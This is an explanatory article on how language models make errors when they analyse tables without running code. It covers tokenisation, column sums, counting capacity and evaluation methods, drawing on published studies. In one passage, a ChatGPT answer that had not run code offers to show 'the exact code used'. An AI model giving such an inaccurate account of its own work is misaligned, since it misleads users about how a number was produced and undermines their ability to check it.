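# How large language models go wrong when they analyse tables directly

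## What it means for a model to analyse a table directly

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude let people chat with such a model, and people now give these products tables as well as prose, such as expense sheets, survey responses and warehouse delivery logs. The user pastes or uploads the table, asks a question in ordinary language and gets back a sentence containing a number.

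A model can get a number from a table in two ways. In direct reading, the model answers from the table's text in its prompt, without running any code. In code execution, the model writes a program, a computer runs it on the data, and the model reports the output. Direct reading is like looking down a printed column and stating the total, while code execution is more like typing a formula into a spreadsheet.

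### From cells to tokens

A table has two dimensions, and a model's input is a single sequence. *Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training* (2025) treats the conversion from one to the other as a primary challenge. Serialisation means writing the table out as a string of text. A survey of the field, *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025), lists the common forms: HTML and Markdown from web pages, LaTeX from PDF documents, JSON from code. Spreadsheets usually export CSV, in which each row takes a line and commas separate the cells. Here is a small delivery log in that form, with the time each order took in days:

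```
order,days
A,2
B,3
C,4
D,3
E,12
F,6
```

On a screen, a value such as 12 sits under its column name, "days". In the comma-separated text that a model reads, "days" appears only in the top line, and the 12 follows the first comma on its own line. This hardly matters in a table with two columns, but with forty, matching a value to its column means counting commas. JSON can repeat the column name beside every value, which removes the need to count but makes the text longer.

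Software then splits the string into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters. The same text can produce different numbers of tokens in different models.

Models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to a table in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), the number 10 takes one token in Llama-3, two in Gemma and Qwen, and three in Mistral and Phi, which add a token for a leading space. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu explain in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) that some developers give every digit its own token, while others have a token for every number of up to three digits and must split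 anything longer. If the splitting runs from the left, 12345 becomes 123 and 45, and 1234 becomes 123 and 4, so the token 123 stands for 12,300 in the first number and 1,230 in the second.

A language model receives the number 12 as a symbol, whereas a spreadsheet stores it as a quantity. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that the model's internal representation of that symbol does not explicitly encode its value. Any sense of size the model has comes indirectly from the way numbers occur in its training text.

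The table's tokens must also fit in the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in and produce in one exchange. Anthropic's *Context windows* puts the maximum for Claude at a million tokens, but the limit for a given product can be much lower. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* gives a window of 128,000 tokens, roughly 200 pages, of which uploaded documents can fill 110,000. If a single text document is longer than that, the product gives the model the first 110,000 tokens and puts the rest only in a search index. Search works well enough for finding a clause in a contract, but not for calculating a mean, which depends on every row.

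### Answering at once, reasoning in writing, running code

When asked for the mean of the six delivery times, a model may output only "5". It has no averaging routine written by a programmer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own strategies during training, and that these are at first inscrutable even to the developers. If the answer is wrong, the user has no intermediate result to inspect.

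Many models can instead write out intermediate steps before giving the answer, which is called written reasoning or chain of thought. For the log, these steps might be 2 + 3 = 5, 5 + 4 = 9, 9 + 3 = 12, 12 + 12 = 24, 24 + 6 = 30, 30 ÷ 6 = 5. The model can use each written sum to work out the next. Anthropic describes this as intermediate work that the model would otherwise compress into its response or skip. Chat products let users choose how much reasoning they get. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists levels from Instant to Pro.

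A model that writes out its reasoning is still reading the table directly. It generates the 24 in "12 + 12 = 24" as a token, without using a calculator.

With code execution, the model might write one line of Python that loads the file and takes the mean of the column "days". Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes how Claude writes a program, runs it in an isolated environment, gets back either the output or an error message, and then writes its reply. The model doesn't need to see most of the data. According to the University of Maine System's *ChatGPT* page, ChatGPT reads the first several rows to learn the column names and data types before it writes any code.

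*LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning* (Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model's written reasoning and a database query produce different answers. The table lists the medals of the fencer Áron Szilágyi, and the question is in which year he won the most golds. The model's reasoning is fluent but doesn't count the golds in each year. It picks out his individual gold at the Tokyo Olympics, calls 2020 his most successful year and answers 2020. The table has one gold for 2020 and two for 2022, so a query that counts golds by year and takes the largest count returns 2022.

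Researchers' labels do not match this division exactly. Kulkarni and colleagues use "direct prompting" for any method that shows the model the raw table, including some in which the model writes a Python program. *Team Anotheroption at SemEval-2025 Task 8* (2025), an entry in a competition on answering questions about tables, describes a purer case of direct reading among its methods, with no code involved. The model receives the question and the dataset converted to Markdown, and answers with a number, a string, a list or a true-or-false value.

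Excel has offered direct reading as a spreadsheet feature. Its COPILOT function pasted the values from a range of cells into a prompt and returned the model's response to the grid. Microsoft told users to avoid it for numerical calculations and lookups, and to use ordinary formulas such as SUM and AVERAGE instead. The function never got past preview, and Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) gave its withdrawal date as 14 September 2026.

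### Why users often cannot tell

Anyone who typed =COPILOT into a spreadsheet cell knew that a language model would answer. In a chat window, users type every question into the same box, and the reply looks much the same whether or not a program ran.

Whether a model runs code or analyses a table directly depends on several things, most of which the user can't see. One is the model's own choice. Anthropic states that Claude runs code for data analysis and non-trivial mathematics but answers simple arithmetic directly, and advises users to ask for code explicitly in borderline cases. It is unclear whether the mean of six numbers, or of sixty, counts as simple arithmetic. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT uses Python "for some data-analysis tasks".

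Whether a model analyses a table directly also depends on the file type. ChatGPT Enterprise normally passes a spreadsheet to Python, but OpenAI warns that if the same table is saved as JSON, ChatGPT will treat it as plain text unless the user asks for code. Users can also paste a table into the chat, as OpenAI's *Analyzing data with ChatGPT* (2026) mentions. The table is then part of the prompt, so the model can answer from it without any tool.

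Settings and usage limits also matter, so two colleagues could ask the same product the same question about the same table and get answers produced in different ways. According to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, users can turn off code execution for themselves, and owners of business accounts can turn it off for everyone on the account. ChatGPT's free tier has a separate usage limit for data analysis, and a paying user who uses up a thinking allowance may continue with another model. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* says that what the product can do with a file depends on the file's contents, the selected model and the available tools.

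The only visible sign that a chat product ran code may be a small button. Paul Bradshaw, who teaches data journalism at Birmingham City University, tested four products with 2025 models for Online Journalism Blog's *I tested AI tools on data analysis*. When they used code, ChatGPT showed a symbol at the end of the response, Gemini a "Show code" button, Copilot an "Analysis" button, and Claude an expandable strip. One ChatGPT answer had no symbol, which meant it had not run code, yet it ended by offering to show "the exact code used".

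Opening the program with the button is a better way to check how the model got a number than asking it afterwards, because someone can read the program, while the model's reply is only more generated text. Displayed reasoning is also an incomplete record. For example, Anthropic returned a summary of the reasoning for its Claude 4 models instead of the full text.

### Four steps, and an error at each

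To answer a question about a table, someone has to find the right rows, read the right cells, compute something from them and report the result. A model that answers immediately may do none of this internally, but these four steps still help show where an answer went wrong. Kulkarni and colleagues test a prompting method with similar steps, in which the model extracts the relevant rows, splits the question into parts, solves each part and combines the solutions.

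Take the delivery log again and ask for the mean. The six times add up to 30, so the answer is 5 days.

Suppose the model misses row E when finding the rows. The five times it does find add up to 18, giving a mean of 3.6. Nothing about 3.6 looks odd, and it is closer to four of the six entries than the true mean is.

The model might also find all six rows but read the 12 as a 2, perhaps because its tokeniser splits the number into digits and one gets lost. The total is then 20 and the mean 3.33.

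The model may also find and read everything correctly, then make a mistake in the addition. A total of 28 instead of 30 gives 4.67, which looks like a careful answer because of its decimals.

A model can calculate correctly and still misreport the result. The median of the six times in the log is 3.5, halfway between the middle values 3 and 4, but presenting it as the mean is an error. Everyday wording makes this kind of mistake more likely. Online Journalism Blog records that when Bradshaw asked for the "typical" pay gap in a dataset with two pay-gap columns, ChatGPT took the median of one column and Gemini the median of the other. Either choice is defensible, so a user who wants a particular number has to name the column and the measure.

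A model may also remark, unprompted, that "deliveries are getting slower". Delivery times do rise down the table, from an average of 3 days in the first three rows to 7 in the last three, but the log has no dates. If the warehouse sorted it by customer, the row order carries no information about time, and reversing the order would make deliveries appear to speed up. The remark is an unsupported conclusion, which is a number or claim presented as a finding from the data even though no computation on the data yields it. It remains unsupported even if the same reply gives the correct mean of 5.

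### Measuring a failure rate

An evaluator needs questions with known answers to measure how often a model fails. Kulkarni and colleagues create them by loading the data into a database, filling in question templates and computing each answer with a query. This method scales to hundreds of thousands of questions, and it requires template writers to decide in advance what "average" or "most recent" means.

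The evaluator then needs a rule for comparing answers. Exact match accepts only the right answer, and a strict version would reject "5.0", "5 days" and "five" when the key reads "5". Evaluators therefore often standardise the format first, and *LTEM* (2026), a study of table formats, uses this kind of normalised exact match. Other evaluators accept any answer within a set tolerance. The mistaken 4.67 is 6.7% below the true mean, so it passes at a tolerance of 10% and fails at 1%. A reported failure rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule was used. Some tests also give partial credit. The benchmark that Dutulescu and colleagues use includes a measure of digit-level accuracy, which would count four of the five digits as right if a model answered 14,136 instead of 14,036, although an invoice with that total would be wrong by a hundred.

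One attempt per question is not enough, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Microsoft warned that the COPILOT function might return different results on recalculation. Evaluators therefore run repeated trials, and the failure rate is the share of trials that end in a wrong answer. More trials make the estimate more precise. Three failures in 20 trials give a rate of 15%, but if the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 3% to 38%. With 300 failures in 2,000 trials, the rate is still 15%, but the interval narrows to roughly 13% to 17%.

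Running a model twenty times on one table measures how consistent it is on that table. A model that misses row E every time will return 3.6 in all twenty runs. To measure how well the model does the task in general, the evaluator needs new tables.

Even a well-run test of this sort usually checks only the final answer. A model that misreads the 12 as 11 and the 6 as 7 still arrives at a total of 30 and scores full marks, because the errors cancel out. The test would also miss the remark about slowing deliveries, because the answer key contains only a number. To catch it, the evaluator has to go through the reply claim by claim and work out what computation on the six rows would produce each one.

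## Sums and averages over a column

A sum is the simplest aggregate (a value computed from many rows), and several others depend on it. A mean is a sum divided by a count, and a percentage share is one sum divided by another. If a model's total for a column is off by 7%, the mean it calculates from that total is also off by 7%.

### McKinney's test

In December 2025 Wes McKinney, who created the Python data library pandas, published a test of how well language models add up columns by reading them directly. The data-science company Posit recommended it in its *2025-12-05 AI Newsletter* (2025) as an in-depth post on models' difficulty with simple arithmetic.

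McKinney gave the models CSV tables with 10, 50 or 100 rows and asked for the sum of the values in each group. The values ranged only from 0 to 10. The models had no tools. McKinney ran each case 100 times.

In the easiest version, all the rows belonged to one group, so the right answer was the column's total. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got it right in 100% of trials with 10 rows, 2% with 50 rows and 0% with 100 rows. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, scored 100% at all three lengths. OpenAI's GPT-5 also answered correctly, but slowly. When accuracy broke down, it did so at around 20 to 25 numbers.

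A hundred trials are enough to show that the difference between 10 and 50 rows is not due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 96% to 100% for 100 successes out of 100, and from 0.2% to 7% for 2 out of 100.

At 50 rows, Opus 4.5 found the exact total 2% of the time, which may be no better than a sensible guess. If the values are whole numbers and each is equally likely, fifty of them add up to 250 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. A program that ignored the table and always printed "250" would then be right about 1.8% of the time.

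McKinney also used tables with ten groups, which is closer to what people ask of a spreadsheet, such as spending by department. A table of 100 rows then has only about ten numbers per group, well below the breakdown point, but the model has to pick out the right rows for each total and get all ten totals right. If each total had an independent 95% chance of being correct, all ten would be correct in only about 60% of tables.

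### Why a fixed error rate doesn't fit

The obvious explanation for the drop is that a model occasionally makes a mistake, and a longer column gives it more chances to make one. If it handles each number correctly with a fixed probability q, independently of the others, and any mistake makes the total wrong, then the chance of a correct total over n numbers is qⁿ.

If Opus 4.5 handles each number correctly with independent probability q, its 2% score at 50 rows means q⁵⁰ = 0.02, so q is about 0.925, or one slip in every 13 numbers. At that rate, there would be almost no correct answers at 100 rows, which is what McKinney found. At 10 rows, about 46% of answers would be correct (0.925¹⁰), but the observed figure was 100%.

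Sampling error can't explain this gap. If the true rate at 50 rows were 7%, the top of its confidence interval, the prediction for 10 rows would rise only to 59%, and the chance of getting 100 out of 100 would still be almost zero. Conversely, a true rate of 96% at 10 rows, the bottom of that interval, implies 83% at 50 rows, where Opus 4.5 scored 2%.

The model is much more accurate on short columns than a fixed error rate would predict, but its accuracy then falls much faster as columns get longer. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found the same mismatch in other repetitive tasks and proposed a reason for it. A transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, uses a mechanism called attention to weigh how much each earlier token matters for the next one. When a model adds two long numbers, for example, it needs only one digit from each number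 and a carry at each step. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that some attention goes to irrelevant tokens, and that the resulting errors build up over the length of the input. The model still outputs the right tokens while the accumulated error is small, but outputs a wrong one once the error crosses a threshold.

Their formula gives the accuracy a for a task of length c:

a = γ(m/2, m/(2rc²)) / Γ(m/2)

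Here r is a noise rate per token, m is roughly the number of directions in which an error could push the output (they write it as q), Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. The curve stays close to 100% for short tasks and then falls away. If m is 4, it simplifies to a = 1 − (1 + u)e^(−u), where u is 2/(rc²). Choosing r so that the curve passes through 2% at 50 rows gives these predictions:

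| Rows | Opus 4.5 in McKinney's test | Fixed chance per number | Threshold formula, m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 46% | 97% |
| 50 | 2% | 2% (fitted) | 2% (fitted) |
| 100 | 0% | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Accuracy drops below half at about 9 numbers under the fixed chance and at about 18 under the threshold formula, which is much closer to the breakdown McKinney saw.

This is weak support for the threshold account, because a formula with two adjustable parameters can easily fit three points. Raju and Netrapalli didn't test column sums or Claude either. They ran about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with written reasoning on, across eight tasks that included reversing lists and multiplying long numbers. The formula fitted well in nearly every case.

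The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro adding two long numbers, where accuracy varied erratically as the numbers got longer. When Raju and Netrapalli changed the prompt to require one digit-by-digit procedure, the formula worked again. They suspect that the model had been using different methods for different lengths. Opus 4.5 could also be switching methods, using one that works for ten numbers and another that fails for fifty. McKinney's scores don't rule this out.

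A longer column requires more additions, but it also has a larger total, and larger numbers might be harder in themselves. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) separates the two effects by comparing the size of the correct answers in problems that models solved and problems that they failed. Answer size made some difference, mainly in multiplication and division, but it did not fully account for the fall in accuracy as the number of arithmetic steps grew.

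### How a model adds without writing anything down

A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed stack of layers. If it answers immediately, it has to compute the first token of the total from the column in a single pass.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) worked out how three fairly small models add two numbers. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and examined the vectors (long lists of values) that represent each number inside the models.

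Part of a number's vector grows steadily with the size of the number. Other parts repeat, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the combined shape as a helix, and the repeating parts are easiest to picture as clock dials. On the dial with period 10, the numbers 4, 24 and 94 sit at the same place because they end in the same digit. On the dial with period 2, even numbers sit at one place and odd numbers at another. Counting from 0 to 100 takes one full turn of the dial with period 100.

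Adding then works like turning the dials. For 24 + 6, the period-10 dial starts at 4 and moves 6 steps to 0. The period-100 dial moves from 24 to 30, and the period-2 dial stays on even. The result that fits all three dials is 30. In GPT-J, attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both numbers to the last position in the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 combine them, and layers 19 to 27 turn the result into an output token.

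To test whether the model uses the helix rather than merely containing it, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with one number changed, then replaced the internal vector for that number with their fitted helix for the original number. This pushed the model back towards the original answer almost as strongly as restoring the model's own vector for the original number did. Nikankin and colleagues offer a competing account, in which models rely on a collection of rules of thumb held in particular neurons, with no definite algorithm.

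The models' procedure for addition is approximate. On sums of just two numbers below 100, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. A model has to process a column of fifty numbers with the same fixed set of layers.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, asked Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B to add between 2 and 11 three-digit numbers without written steps, with 5,000 problems for each count. The accuracy of all three models fell sharply as the count rose.

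People add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. A model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to choose the first digit before it has written the others. Baeumel and colleagues propose that models predict the carry by looking ahead just one digit. This is enough for 147 + 293, because the middle digits, 4 and 9, add up to 13, so there must be a carry and the answer starts with 4. For 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so whether there is a carry depends on the last digits. The model doesn't look that far ahead, so it has to guess whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

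They calculate that a model with this habit would get the first digit of a two-number sum right 97.4% of the time. Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. But the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, when 9 is the most common. With random digits the prediction should be 95%, so Gemma's score matches it less closely than it appears to. They also built five smaller sets of problems around different kinds of carry, which provide better evidence. Both models did well when looking one digit ahead was enough to determine the carry, and struggled when it wasn't.

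With more numbers to add, the carry can be larger and the model has to guess more often. Under this rule, with random digits, the first digit is in doubt for 10% of two-number sums, 30% of four-number sums and 90% of ten-number sums. A model that immediately gives the total of a ten-row expense column may therefore have guessed the first digit, which matters most.

Generating totals one digit at a time can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because Llama-3 writes a three-digit total as one token and its accuracy fell too. The models tested were also small ones from 2023 and 2024. Opus 4.5 made no errors in 100 trials of adding ten numbers, although the numbers were smaller.

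### What the splitting of numbers does

The errors also show signs of how a tokeniser splits numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two random numbers of equal length and write just the answer, with 100 problems for every length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model that worked without code, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, became less accurate as the numbers got longer. Most were already making a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

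Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 63% of those by GPT-5 and 92% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. One is misalignment, in which the model adds digits with different place values. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left gets 5,679,006. The other is a carrying error, in which the model carries when a column of digits adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

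How models misalign numbers depends on how their tokenisers split them. GPT-5's tokeniser, like some others, splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and the model was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter token at the end. When Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned two numbers, it was most often by three places, the width of one token. The Gemini models, which appear to use a token for every digit, typically misaligned them by one place. Models with a token for every digit made more misalignment errors overall, so grouping digits may help as long as the groups are all the same size.

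Bie and colleagues took problems with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many carries each model got through before its first error. The results were often close to what a fixed, independent chance of error at each carry would produce. The same kind of assumption fails for Opus 4.5's column totals in McKinney's test, but it describes, at least roughly, some of the errors within one long addition.

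How much this matters for a table depends on the column. Few spreadsheets contain 20-digit numbers, but many have amounts of different lengths, such as 980 next to 1,204,500, and the model has to line up their digits from text in which they aren't aligned. None of this helps to explain McKinney's result, because his values have one or two digits, which leaves little to misalign.

### Keeping a running total

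GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 both reason in writing before they answer, while Opus 4.5 does so only if the user turns the feature on. McKinney's test can't show whether written reasoning kept GPT-OSS-120B at 100%, because the models also differ in their training, size and tokenisers, any of which could have affected the results.

Isolating the effect of written reasoning requires switching it on and off in the same model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) did this with Qwen3.8 27B, a recent model from Alibaba, which he ran on his own hardware to rule out hidden use of a calculator. The model had to add two numbers of 1 to 13 digits each and give the answer in words. It got 1,195 of 5,070 sums right (23.6%) with reasoning off and 167 of 169 (98.8%) with reasoning on.

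The second run had only one sum for each combination of lengths, compared with 30 in the first, but sampling error could not produce a difference that large. Part of the failure without reasoning must come from having to answer in words. When the first number had 13 digits and the second had one, the model was right 37% of the time, and with the short number first it was right 17% of the time, although such a sum involves little more than copying the longer number. Accuracy also depended heavily on the addition itself, falling from 90% for two three-digit numbers to 47% for two six-digit numbers and 0% for two thirteen-digit numbers.

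In the reasoning that Willison published from the larger sums, the model wrote the two numbers one above the other with spaces between the digits, added from right to left and noted each carry. Writing down the steps meant it did not have to produce the leading digit first, and spacing out the digits let it keep the columns aligned.

In a table, the equivalent is a running total like the one for the delivery log, which turns a column of fifty numbers into 49 small additions. Raju and Netrapalli point out that writing also removes small internal errors, because the model has to pick each token from a fixed list and an error too small to change the choice disappears. A written subtotal of 127 is exactly 127, however uncertain the calculation behind it was. Running totals take more time and tokens, as GPT-5's slow answers suggest.

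Summing a long column step by step requires each addition to be extremely reliable. If a model gets 99% of additions right, it will sum a column of 100 numbers without error only 37% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was right in all 100 trials at that length. If it added one number at a time and its errors were independent, its error rate was probably below one in 2,700 additions.

Written steps also introduce their own errors. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) gives examples from word problems in which models had to add many quantities. In one, the model first listed nine numbers correctly: 64, 256, 32, 32, 16, 48, 64, 48 and 32. It then added them one at a time, but added 48 three times instead of twice and got 640 instead of 592. Every addition it wrote was correct, so a reader would notice the extra 48 only by comparing the steps with the original list.

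This mistake is more likely in columns because values repeat. In a table like McKinney's, with 100 rows and whole numbers from 0 to 10, each value appears about nine times, so "the 7 after the 3" may describe several places. Counting also requires keeping track of one's position among identical items, and there too models usually fail beyond a certain length, called their counting capacity.

Models don't always add one number at a time, either. In another example from *Shattered Compositionality*, the model wrote out 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 5 + 3 + 4 + 6 and gave the answer as 32 instead of 28. It did the whole addition in one pass, even though the output looks like written reasoning. In a third example, the model left 100 kg of guavas out of a total harvest and reported 4,000 kg instead of 3,900 kg. The paper classes this as a missing item, but the eight quantities the model included add up to 3,800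 kg, so it also made an arithmetic error.

Raju and Netrapalli reduced such errors in multiplication by telling the model to rewrite each number as a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Numbering the rows in a running total might also help, by making a skipped or repeated row visible, but Raju and Netrapalli did not try labelling on columns.

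### A mean that went wrong

*ASTRA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that shows these failures in a more realistic table. The task was to find the average standard error of product sales from month 1 to month 18. The first four months were blank, which left 14 values with a sum of about 51,596 and a mean of 3,685.45.

Guo and colleagues tested several existing methods for answering questions about tables on this question. Two of them, GraphOTTER and EEDP, had a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 do the arithmetic in text. Both found the right 14 values and tried to average them. GraphOTTER got a sum of 48,154 and a mean of 3,439.61. EEDP wrote out the values with plus signs between them and got a sum of 47,596.35 and a mean of 3,399.74.

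The two sums are too low by 6.7% and 7.8%. EEDP's sum is almost exactly 4,000 below the true one, with the hundreds, tens and units all correct, so the error seems to lie in the thousands, possibly from a mistake in carrying. GraphOTTER's sum is about 3,440 too low, which is close to one month's entry (the two values that Guo and colleagues quote from the table are 3,355.12 and 3,220.81). The model may have skipped a month while adding and then divided by 14 anyway. Neither explanation is certain, since only the totals are known.

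Guo and colleagues' own method had the model write a short program for the same question, and it returned the exact mean.

They also examined 60 wrong answers from their system, which produces one answer by reasoning in text and another by running code. They attributed 12 of the 60 mainly to arithmetic or numerical comparison, mostly in the text answers. They drew 20 cases each from questions where only the text answer failed, only the code answer failed, or both did, so 12 in 60 isn't an estimate of how common such errors are. The grading may also have hidden some arithmetic errors, because GPT-5 marked the answers and was told to allow "slight numerical errors".

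## Counting rows and working out rates

Every mean, percentage and rate has a count as its denominator. In Guo and colleagues' sales example, both methods that got the mean wrong made their mistake in the sum and divided by the right number of months. A model can also get the sum right and divide by the wrong number of rows, and the answer alone doesn't show which mistake it made.

### How a miscount changes a rate

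The six delivery times in the log add up to 30 days, so the mean is 5 days. A model that counts seven rows gets 4.29 days, and one that counts five gets 6. If an order is late after five days, two of the six are late, or 33%, but a model that counts five rows gets 40%.

If a is the relative error in the numerator and b is the relative error in the denominator, then:

reported rate = true rate × (1 + a) / (1 + b)

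Suppose a longer log has 400 orders and 32 of them are late, so the true rate is 8%. A model that finds all the late orders but counts only 300 rows (b = −25%) reports 10.7%. When the event is rare, miscounting by one order changes the rate more in the numerator than in the denominator. Missing one late order lowers the rate to 7.75%, while leaving one on-time order out of the total raises it only to 8.02%.

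If a sum and a row count are both too low or both too high, the errors partly cancel in the mean. GraphOTTER's sum in the sales example was too low by about one month's entry, so dividing it by 13 instead of 14 would have given 3,704, within 1% of the true mean.

Comparing the rates of two groups takes four counts, and a modest error in one of them can reverse the result. If a northern warehouse has 12 late orders out of 150 (8.0%) and a southern one has 10 out of 110 (9.1%), the northern one has the lower rate. A model that counts only 130 northern orders calculates its rate as 9.2% and ranks it worse.

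### Counting identical items

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models without tools to count the a's in strings such as "a, a, a, a". They started with one item, added one at a time, and marked an answer right only if the count was exact.

They report each model's counting capacity, the length of a sequence of identical items up to which it returns the exact count more often than not. The length at the first wrong answer would be a poor measure, because that answer is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model got at least one longer sequence right after its first error. (There are more measurements than models because many models ran with reasoning both on and off.)

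Dai and Fan find the capacity by splitting the record of right and wrong answers at each length in turn. For each split, they calculate how likely the record would be if the model had one accuracy above one half before the split and another below one half after it. The capacity is the split that makes the record most likely, provided that two accuracies fit the record clearly better than one.

For example, a model might be right at every length up to 49 except 23, and wrong from 50 to 60 except at 54. A split at 49 gives an accuracy of 98% up to that length and 9% after it, and no other split fits as well, so the model's capacity is 49. A split at 22, just before the first error, would break the rule because the model is right at 71% of the lengths that follow.

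Some measurements ended because the model ran out of output tokens. In all the others, the model lost count, at a median of 50 items. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, had the highest capacity, 627 items, with reasoning on.

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 158 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
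| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |

Two scans of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. This variation is far too small to explain the fall from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Across all developers, the median capacity was 35 for models released in 2023 and 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. The 2023 group has only four models. From 2024 to 2026, the median capacity roughly doubled, from 27 to 56.

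Accuracy falls abruptly. In the models that Dai and Fan scanned repeatedly, it went from 80% to 20% over a median of 26 items, about a tenth of the capacity. If each item carried a fixed chance of error, the decline would be much slower, and a model with a capacity of 50 would drop below 80% at about 16 items and reach 20% only at about 116. Raju and Netrapalli's threshold formula comes closer, but with m at 4, the value that roughly matched McKinney's column sums, the fall from 80% to 20% would still span two-thirds of the capacity.

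The wrong answers follow patterns too. Some are round numbers that a model returns whatever the true count is. Others miss the true count by a fixed amount, often exactly 100. In one scan, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors past its capacity of about 350, and 32 were exactly 100 too low. The error persisted when Dai and Fan asked for the count in words, with answers such as "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297 items, so writing the final digits doesn't cause it. A slip in the model's reasoning text still could.

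In a log of 412 orders with 33 late, miscounting the total as 312 would get only the first digit wrong but would raise the calculated late rate from 8.0% to 10.6%.

Small changes in the text can also change a model's capacity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning had a capacity of 370 when commas separated the items and 97 when vertical bars did, as in Markdown tables. The same change made little difference for GPT-5.4 (189 with commas and 170 with vertical bars). Across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the sequence, the choice of model accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale) and the way the sequence was written accounted for 6%.

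Counting capacity doesn't predict how well a model adds up a column. Claude Opus 4.5 can count 580 identical items without reasoning, yet in McKinney's test it almost never added 50 small numbers correctly. GPT-OSS-120B, with a counting capacity of 101, summed 100 numbers correctly every time.

### Why written reasoning doesn't help

Dai and Fan compared how 77 models counted with reasoning on and off. The median change in performance was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many output tokens with reasoning on. Reasoning might be expected to help because a model can write out a running count, just as it can break a long sum into small steps by writing out a running total.

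The proposed explanation is that a model counting a sequence of a's can't connect its notes to the sequence. It might write "50 so far", but the note doesn't show which a was the fiftieth, and all the a's look the same. To continue from there, the model would have to count again.

One way around this is to copy out the sequence with a number beside each item. Dai and Fan's copying test suggests that some models could count further this way, since Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 identical items exactly, five times its counting capacity of 89. The counting prompt may have discouraged this method because it asked for one integer and no explanation. Dai and Fan report that they found no prompt that raises capacity, but apart from switching reasoning on, they tried only long neutral introductions. The median change of zero therefore describes how models reason without being given a method, and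 a better method might raise capacity.

### The count inside the model

A model that gives the wrong count may still contain some record of the right one. Dai and Fan tested this in six open-weight models. At several layers, they fitted a weighted sum of the model's internal values to the true count, then tried it on new sequences. In the early layers, the rounded result was exactly right 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. By the last layer, that figure had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points.

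When the true count exceeds a model's capacity, the early-layer estimate still rises with the count, though more slowly, while the last-layer estimate falls. The early layers' rough estimate therefore doesn't reach the output, and no layer holds the exact number at these counts.

Researchers can sometimes read a value from a model that the model doesn't use. When Dai and Fan changed the count they could read at the last token of the prompt, the answer almost never changed. They had more success when they replaced the internal states of the last eight to twelve items with states from a sequence of a different length. GPT-OSS-20B then counted on from the other sequence's total in 10 of 13 cases, and two other models did so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18. This indicates that the working count is spread over the items.

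Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, reached a stronger conclusion from five small Llama and Qwen models. Asked to count ten space-separated repetitions of "apple", two of the Qwen models answered 10, the smaller Llama and the smallest Qwen answered 8, and the larger Llama answered 14. In the middle layers of the failing models, a weighted sum like Dai and Fan's recovered the count almost perfectly. Venkatesh traced each wrong answer to a single processing block about nine-tenths of the way through the network, and removing that block changed the answer.

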